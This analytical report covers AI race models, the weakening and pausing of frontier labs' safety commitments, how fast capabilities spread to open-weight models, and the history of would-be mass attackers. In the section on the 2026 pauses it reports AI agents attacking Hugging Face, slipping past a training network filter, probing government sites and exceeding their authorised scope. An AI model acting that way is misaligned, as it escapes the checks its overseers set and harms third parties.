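A player who is more careful than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to match without adding risk, because the loosest player has already set the risk for everyone. Doing so improves its own chance of winning, so it relaxes them, even if its view of how bad a catastrophe would be hasn't changed. The only real decision is whether to go further than everyone else. The most reckless player, the one who values victory most relative to survival, is the most tempted to do so, and therefore alone determines which levels of risk are stable.

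In Polborn's worked example, the most reckless player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If a 10% stronger product multiplies a player's odds of beating a rival by 1.3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7% with two competitors and 4.5% with five. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by 17, the risks are 42% and 32%. These figures are for the safest stable outcome. Total recklessness is also always stable, because no player gains by holding back when the others don't. If a technological advantage is decisive enough, total recklessness is the only stable outcome.

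### Why the models disagree about numbers

The two models differ over who bears the risk of recklessness. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join. In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins, and its own loss is the same however many others die with it.

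The two models also differ on whether the gain from recklessness depends on the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, recklessness raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams compete. In Polborn's, a small edge is less likely to be enough to win when there are more competitors.

Polborn's result is less reassuring than it sounds because it assumes that no newcomer is more reckless than the most reckless existing player. In the example with the 17-fold odds, five players run a 32% risk, but if one of them values victory twice as highly as the previous most reckless player did, the risk rises to 48%, which is higher than with two players. Polborn also assumes that all players test the same threshold, so ten players at one level are no more dangerous than one. If each player had an independent chance of causing an accident, the total risk would grow with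 the number of players. The result therefore applies better to a few similar laboratories than to a world where many people run downloaded models.

Polborn has since co-written a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

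An economist's model from November 2026 suggests how both results on numbers could be partly right. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows laboratories from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose the total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. The chance of catastrophe is then 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each laboratory instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join, as Polborn's players do, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories. (The 75% is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases and not as forecasts.)

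Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early to gain the advantage of moving first, but may also make them delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### What rivals can see

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close to an argument for openness, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' finding about knowledge seems to favour secrecy. In its model, two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each can see when the other stops. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each firm prefers to stop if its rival will too, so a firm can safely stop first, knowing that the other will notice and follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

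*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is, with the leader waiting for safety research to catch up. At levels of danger in between, either can happen. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

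The two models disagree mostly because one concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities and the other knowledge of their conduct. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, and a leader can learn from public information how close the second team is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other's conduct and react to it. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped would probably help, while a ranking of everyone's capabilities might make a close race more reckless. But learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

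There is little experimental evidence to decide between these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour affected how safely people played a short game. These results came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to produce chance findings than tests planned in advance. Players also risked only their own outcomes, so the game did not test how people behave when one player can ruin everyone.

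### Whether there is a prize for finishing first

This pressure depends on how much there is to win. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing, who mostly have the United States and China in mind, overestimate the gains. The advocates see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Their case assumes that whoever gets AGI first will be able to dominate everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. A Lawfare critique adds that AI knowledge leaks and rivals copy it quickly, so running ahead often speeds competitors up. It also argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover's market.

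The race would be safer if arriving early brought a smaller advantage. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of commercial leadership by 2.5. If arriving early counts for half as much, the chance of catastrophe with three laboratories falls from 75% to 49%. Gan also finds that if all laboratories published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead. He notes that real releases come with delays, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. His model also covers only the danger from misaligned AI during development, so it leaves out what users might do with the published capabilities.

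Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the danger continues after someone builds the first AGI. An AGI could escape control, or somebody could misuse one that obeys. States might go to war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Repeated disruptions could weaken society until it collapses, or people could gradually hand over so much to machines that they no longer control events. Several of these could happen long after the first AGI appears.

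Armstrong and colleagues' model ends when the first AI either works or causes a disaster. But if the winner cannot dominate the losers, it also cannot stop them from finishing their own AIs, and the second and third teams may be less careful than the first. A smaller advantage from winning therefore gives teams less reason to race, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the teams that finish later.

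Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Their argument is more convincing for governments than for companies, which can lose customers and investors by falling behind even if no one ever dominates the others.

### What happened to the companies' promises

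The clearest evidence of erosion is in the companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to model capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' case with public information, where the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

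OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is similar to that of Polborn's careful player, because a rival has already raised the risk. But OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, which may change the clause.

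A defender of these changes could say that a lone pause achieves little. Gan's model partly supports this, since one laboratory's restraint reduces risk much less than the same limit on all of them. Whether rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down or speeding up depends on the size of the prize for leading relative to what every surviving laboratory keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can make a convincing commitment. Even if Anthropic was right to drop the pledge, it made its promise of caution depend on how close its rivals were.

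### The pauses of 2026

At the end of 2025, Dasdan could still write in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preliminary paper on coordination failures, that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Within a year, two of the leading developers had paused some of their work.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

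OpenAI paused again in September, halting most training and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident of better safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent had slipped past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government sites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

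These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim, that no company can stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that a company's written policies are a poor guide to whether it will do so. Moonshot AI in China chose to limit its model's hacking ability, so restraint is not confined to the leading American companies.

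OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against the race models because they followed failures that had already happened. A company whose agents break into other people's computers also has self-interested reasons to stop them, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its own network. In the models, the problem comes from risks that fall mostly on others, or that one firm's caution does little to reduce. A harder test would be whether a company gives up its lead because of a danger that has not yet caused it public embarrassment. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public release, though it was already under scrutiny for earlier incidents.

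Nobody knows how long these companies would have paused without competitors. A two-week pause could mean that the repairs took two weeks, or that they needed two months and the company felt it could not wait. The public record is also lopsided, because companies have good reason to announce pauses, which make them look responsible, but will rarely disclose that they cut a safety test short.

### Pledges to pace the frontier

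Some company leaders have said they would rather slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support for slowing down, according to Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer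 scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI progress. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

Altman's response is an example of a rival copying a higher standard instead of a lower one. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so the exchange is weak evidence that a rival would match real restraint. The same is true of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. Gan points out that it requires safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. He also calculates that requiring every laboratory to devote 25%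 of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the laboratories would race harder in response. If they also agreed on a common speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

Embedded evaluators could still make such an agreement easier to reach. They might see capabilities that a company has not yet released, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For this to work, the evaluators would have to be free to tell rivals or a regulator what they had seen.

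## How fast do capabilities spread beyond the leading developers?

Someone who wants a capability that only the leading developers have can train their own model, alone or with others over the internet, and training gets cheaper every year. They can also rediscover the leaders' methods, train a model on the answers of the leaders' models, or steal a model. The easiest route is to wait until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and this is also the route researchers have measured best.

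### The falling cost of training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons why training gets cheaper. Better chips do more calculations per dollar, and for the chips used in machine learning that number has doubled about every two years. Better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result, and in image recognition the number halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

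Actual prices have fallen at a similar rate. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, nearly a four-fold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, about a three-fold fall each year.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by a constant factor *r* every year. After *t* years it costs $1 billion divided by *r*^*t*, so it reaches $1 million, which a small company could afford, when *r*^*t* = 1,000, or *t* = ln 1,000 / ln *r*.

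| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

The three-fold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The two highest rates come from a rough analysis by Aaron Scher, published on LessWrong in December 2025. The six-fold rate is a value between those estimates.

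The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues studied models up to 2023 and counted only gains from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later stages, such as training models to reason. He also followed the cheapest model to reach each level. Some cheap models learn from the outputs of larger ones, and their cost looks lower if the estimate leaves out the cost of training the larger model.

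The choice of models to compare can also distort the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of xAI's Grok 4 less than five months after Grok 4's release, with under a hundredth of the estimated training computation. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so this comparison doesn't show that the computation needed to reach that score fell 100-fold in five months.

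Ho's and Scher's rates also don't account for chips getting cheaper. If chips continue to improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, the longest time in the table falls from 6.3 years to 4.8. The highest rates are the least certain, but even the lowest rate would make today's most expensive capabilities affordable to many more organisations within a decade.

### Why the leader's advantage can grow at the same time

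Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training does not necessarily erode the leaders' advantage, because it has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, which helps everyone, including whoever spends the most.

Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training a model and another spends $10 million, while costs fall three-fold a year. After two years, $10 million buys what $90 million did at the start, so the smaller company can now afford a dangerous capability that originally cost $90 million. If the leader has tripled its spending each year, it now spends $9 billion, which buys what $81 billion did at the start. Measured this way, its advantage has grown from 100-fold to 900-fold, even though the dangerous capability has spread.

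Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders have raised their spending much faster than other developers and may also keep their own algorithmic discoveries secret. The leaders are therefore likely to come across new dangers first, which gives everyone else some warning. But once a smaller actor has a dangerous capability, the leader's further progress does not take it away, and the lead then makes people safer only if better models can protect them against weaker ones. Like Amodei, Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about this in biotechnology than in cybersecurity, where a leader's model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

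The leader's advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that problem gains almost nothing. Some harmful tasks may have a similar ceiling, which would let less advanced developers catch up completely.

### Rediscovery, distillation and theft

Followers can save money by copying the leaders' ideas. Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. In one of its cases, a team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In another, several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch estimates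 that training DeepSeek's version, R1, took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Knowing that something is possible may also encourage rivals to put more effort into it.

Ho nevertheless doubts that rediscovery can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that knew exactly how to copy a new model might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models) still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their work.

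Distillation helps followers more than leaders. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Ho, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

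How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the new model and on the subject. R1 scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62% on the same tests, while one with 1.5 billion scored 84% and 34%. Anyone who judged the smaller model by its mathematics score alone would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

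Distilled models tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Models also usually learn to reason across many kinds of problem through extensive trial and error of their own. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computation a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A joint British and American evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

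Theft can transfer all of a model's capabilities at once, because its weights are a file. The thief does not pay for training or have to wait for anyone to publish the model. Pilz and colleagues, like Bergal, count theft among the ways capabilities spread. It is hard to know how often it happens, since thieves hide what they have taken and victims may not notice. Published estimates of the diffusion lag would not include stolen copies, so they describe only the lag for people who obtain models openly.

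### Training over the internet

Leading developers train their models in large data centres, where thousands of chips exchange results over very fast connections. Home connections are far too slow for this. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by the same method would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

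Decentralised projects get round this by communicating less. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, then shared only a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. The participants averaged these summaries to produce a common model for the next round. Anybody with the right hardware could join or leave without permission. To guard against cheating, a validator tested whether contributions improved the model on small samples of data and decided which to include.

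Lidin and colleagues call this the largest run of its kind to date. The table compares it with two others and with Grok 4, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 calculations. The figures for the three runs use the standard approximation of six calculations per parameter per training token.

| Run | Participants | Parameters | Calculations | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
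| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors, up to 14 machines | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | about 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Open to all, about 20 at a time | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Open to all, 330 machines in total | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 19,000 |

Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on several tests of common sense. Participation in its training was open only in a limited sense, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* reports about 20 participants.

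Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of people training AI on their own machines. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, reports that most of the 330 machines used to train it had consumer graphics chips. Training took 40 days and was 63% as efficient as a comparable data-centre run. The consumer machines could take part because each held only a piece of the model, but the full model was still far smaller than any frontier model.

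Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while leading developers' runs were growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, because somebody has to supply the chips, and does not expect decentralised runs to reach the frontier this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could manage a run as large as those of leading developers in 2025. Decentralised runs would also need more computation for the same result, perhaps six times as much with 10,000 participants.

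Training models over the internet is therefore not yet a way for reckless people to get the most dangerous capabilities. Someone acting alone would do better to download a finished model than to persuade hundreds of strangers to help train one. Internet training matters because there may be no company or large data centre for a government to supervise. If the training runs keep growing, models that a government cannot control through data centres will become more capable, even if they remain far behind the best.

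### How far behind are published models?

In Epoch AI's main estimate of the diffusion lag, open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far on its index and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

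This method favours open-weight models. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random selections of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which also suggests a lag longer than four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

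Other general estimates are similar. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and finds that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60, well ahead of GLM-5.2 at 51.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking on two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first consisted of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that normally require a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

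The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps and about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it. AISI has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks, so it gives this test less weight. The networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not prove that a model could attack a well-protected company.

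AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Later measurements that year are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, was six to seven months behind on 16 October 2026. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

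These estimates do not show a clear trend. The lag grew slightly on Epoch's general index and shrank in AISI's hacking tests. The October figure comes from a different hacking index, so it does not show that the lag has since grown again. The lag was longer for some earlier models. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, but they produced a very capable reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's first.

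All these figures describe capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, so they do not show how long the newest ones will take to spread. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. The time until they do is called the adaptation buffer, and society can use it to prepare.

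### What slows the spread

The supply of chips is the most important limit. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. American export controls and China's less advanced chip industry hold Chinese developers back, although they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Ho thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term.

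A downloaded model also needs hardware, and the largest ones do not fit on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before. Someone limited to their own computer may therefore be further behind than the general lag suggests, but they can rent a larger computer.

The cost of running a model is a weak obstacle to a single attack. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Costs matter more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once.

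Developers can slow the spread further by not releasing their best models. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know what it can do. Its developer can still use it to speed up its own research, which Ho expects to become a considerable advantage within a few years. Holding models back also makes published lags too short. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the published lag is four months, but the capability first existed seven months earlier.

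Other makers of open-weight models may join DeepSeek in limiting what they publish. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed releases and then said it would "eventually" publish versions of its next models. Baidu, by contrast, began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. A few such decisions could considerably lengthen or shorten the lag behind the leading developers.

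Test scores can make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. These models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones, according to Epoch AI. It therefore warns that its four-month figure may be too low. The AI newsletter Interconnects also doubts that a popular index represents the true frontier, and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". It expects them to stay close in coding, where there is plenty of public data and a computer can check whether an answer works.

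Coding ability is also useful for hacking, so the lag may be shortest in one of the areas where misuse is a concern. Open-weight models are also good at more than tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

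## How many people want mass harm, and does AI give them the means?

A dangerous capability can spread within months and still do little damage if the people who want mass harm can't use it. Amodei argues that this has protected the world so far, because someone who can release a plague today is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. The people most able to kill on a huge scale may therefore be less likely than others to want to. Amodei fears that AI could remove this protection by giving a disturbed loner the ability of a trained virologist.

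AI would break this link if it could supply the missing skill. Amodei worries less about a chatbot that recites facts than about one that guides an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does. He accepts that some capable people have wanted to kill, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. But he thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual.

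### The education of terrorists

Research on terrorists' backgrounds seems to contradict this argument. Peter Bergen reviews this research in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2006 he and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, including those of 11 September 2001. All the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog later studied 335 terrorists and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had gone to university.

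Amodei answers that if an attack requires a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, even if most of those who want to carry it out are not. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack and only 50 of them are skilled.

| | People who want to attack | Chance of success now | Successes now | Successes if AI closed the skill gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
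| Skilled | 50 | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Unskilled | 950 | 1% | 9.5 | 380 |

Skilled people make up 5% of those who want to attack but 68% of those who succeed. If AI gave everyone the same chance of success as skilled people, successful attacks would rise from about 30 to 400, and most of the attackers would be people whom no study of past terrorists would have included.

This answer fits Bergen and Pandey's sample well, because all 79 took part in attacks that succeeded. It is less convincing for militants in general, since nobody needs an engineering degree to join a violent group. If people who want mass harm are often well educated, the pool of unskilled attackers that AI could help is smaller than Amodei fears, though more people may already be close to being able to cause such harm. But a civil engineering degree is little help in working with a virus, so even an educated terrorist may lack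 much of the knowledge that AI could provide.

### Who would want to kill everyone

The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile Torres, complained in 2016 that researchers had written a great deal about tools that could end civilisation and very little about who would use them. Torres's later work distinguishes four kinds of people who might do so deliberately:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world has to end, usually so that a better one can replace it.
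- Misguided moral actors conclude from an ethical theory that humanity should not exist, for instance because its extinction would end all human suffering.
- Ecoterrorists of the most extreme kind want to remove human beings for the sake of the rest of nature.
- Idiosyncratic actors have personal reasons, such as rage or a wish for notoriety. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote about wanting to kill all of humanity.

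Most terrorists do not belong to any of these groups. They have a cause, and supporters whom they do not want to kill. Amodei suggests that a biological attack might not appeal to violent people because it could easily infect the attacker, does not suit the military fantasies many of them have, and is hard to aim at particular victims. These drawbacks would deter a nationalist much more than somebody who wants everyone dead. He also fears that advances in biology could eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would make biological weapons more attractive to a different set of killers.

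Torres's categories do not show how many such people exist, and the number would be very hard to find out. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy humanity, there would be about 800 worldwide. A survey of 10,000 people would almost certainly miss them all, and any respondent who did want this would have good reason to lie.

Terrorism databases do not solve this problem, because they record attacks rather than what people wanted to do. Someone who wanted to use a plague but couldn't appears in the data as a gunman, or does not appear at all. According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian for the American think tank CSIS. They attribute the pattern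 partly to caution, because experiments take time and money and give the police more chances to notice. But the pattern would look much the same if many terrorists wanted deadlier weapons and could not make them.

Past choices of weapon are also a poor guide to future ones. Amodei observes that violent people copy one another. In the United States, serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change. A first successful biological attack might lead others to attempt the same.

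The historical record sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. No terrorist has yet caused mass deaths with a contagious germ, but if the chance of such an attack had been 3.7% in every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 5% chance of reaching 2025 without one. A risk of 3.7% a year adds up to 31% over a decade, so 80 years without such an attack are compatible with anything from a negligible danger to a very serious one, and those years came before AI could help attackers.

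Expert estimates cannot replace this missing evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about the following five years. On average, the experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe at more than 10%, even with practical precautions. But the category combines engineered germs with hacking, and a financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of expert beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

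### What earlier attackers achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had almost everything that would-be mass killers are said to lack. According to CTC Sentinel, it had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited from among Japan's best young scientists. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult but failed. In 1993 members released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but the strain was one used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

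The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people, or 14 counting a victim who died of her injuries in 2020, and injured many more. Bergen considers the death toll small for an attack in a crowded, enclosed space by a group with such resources.

Richard Danzig, a former American Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the Aum cult for a 2011 report. They found that its rigid hierarchy led to bad decisions, which suggests that a better-run group might have got further. They also found that members kept going despite accidents and failures. Aum worked on these weapons for about five years, which bears on the objection that people who want mass harm lack patience. Danzig and his colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers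 are empty and some are loaded.

The attacker in the 2001 anthrax attacks almost certainly did have the expertise. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher with access to secure laboratories, had acted alone. He died before trial. If the FBI was right, the case shows that a highly trained specialist can want to kill. It also shows that expertise does not guarantee many deaths, since anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people with guns at an Orlando nightclub in 2016.

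Later groups had even less success:

- Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007. The CIA officer in charge of operations against the bombers said that the explosions killed people but the gas did not.
- The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and controlled more people than live in New York City. It made mustard gas, but at lower concentrations than the armies of the First World War had used.
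- Several jihadists tried to make the poison ricin, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025. None of them managed to use it.

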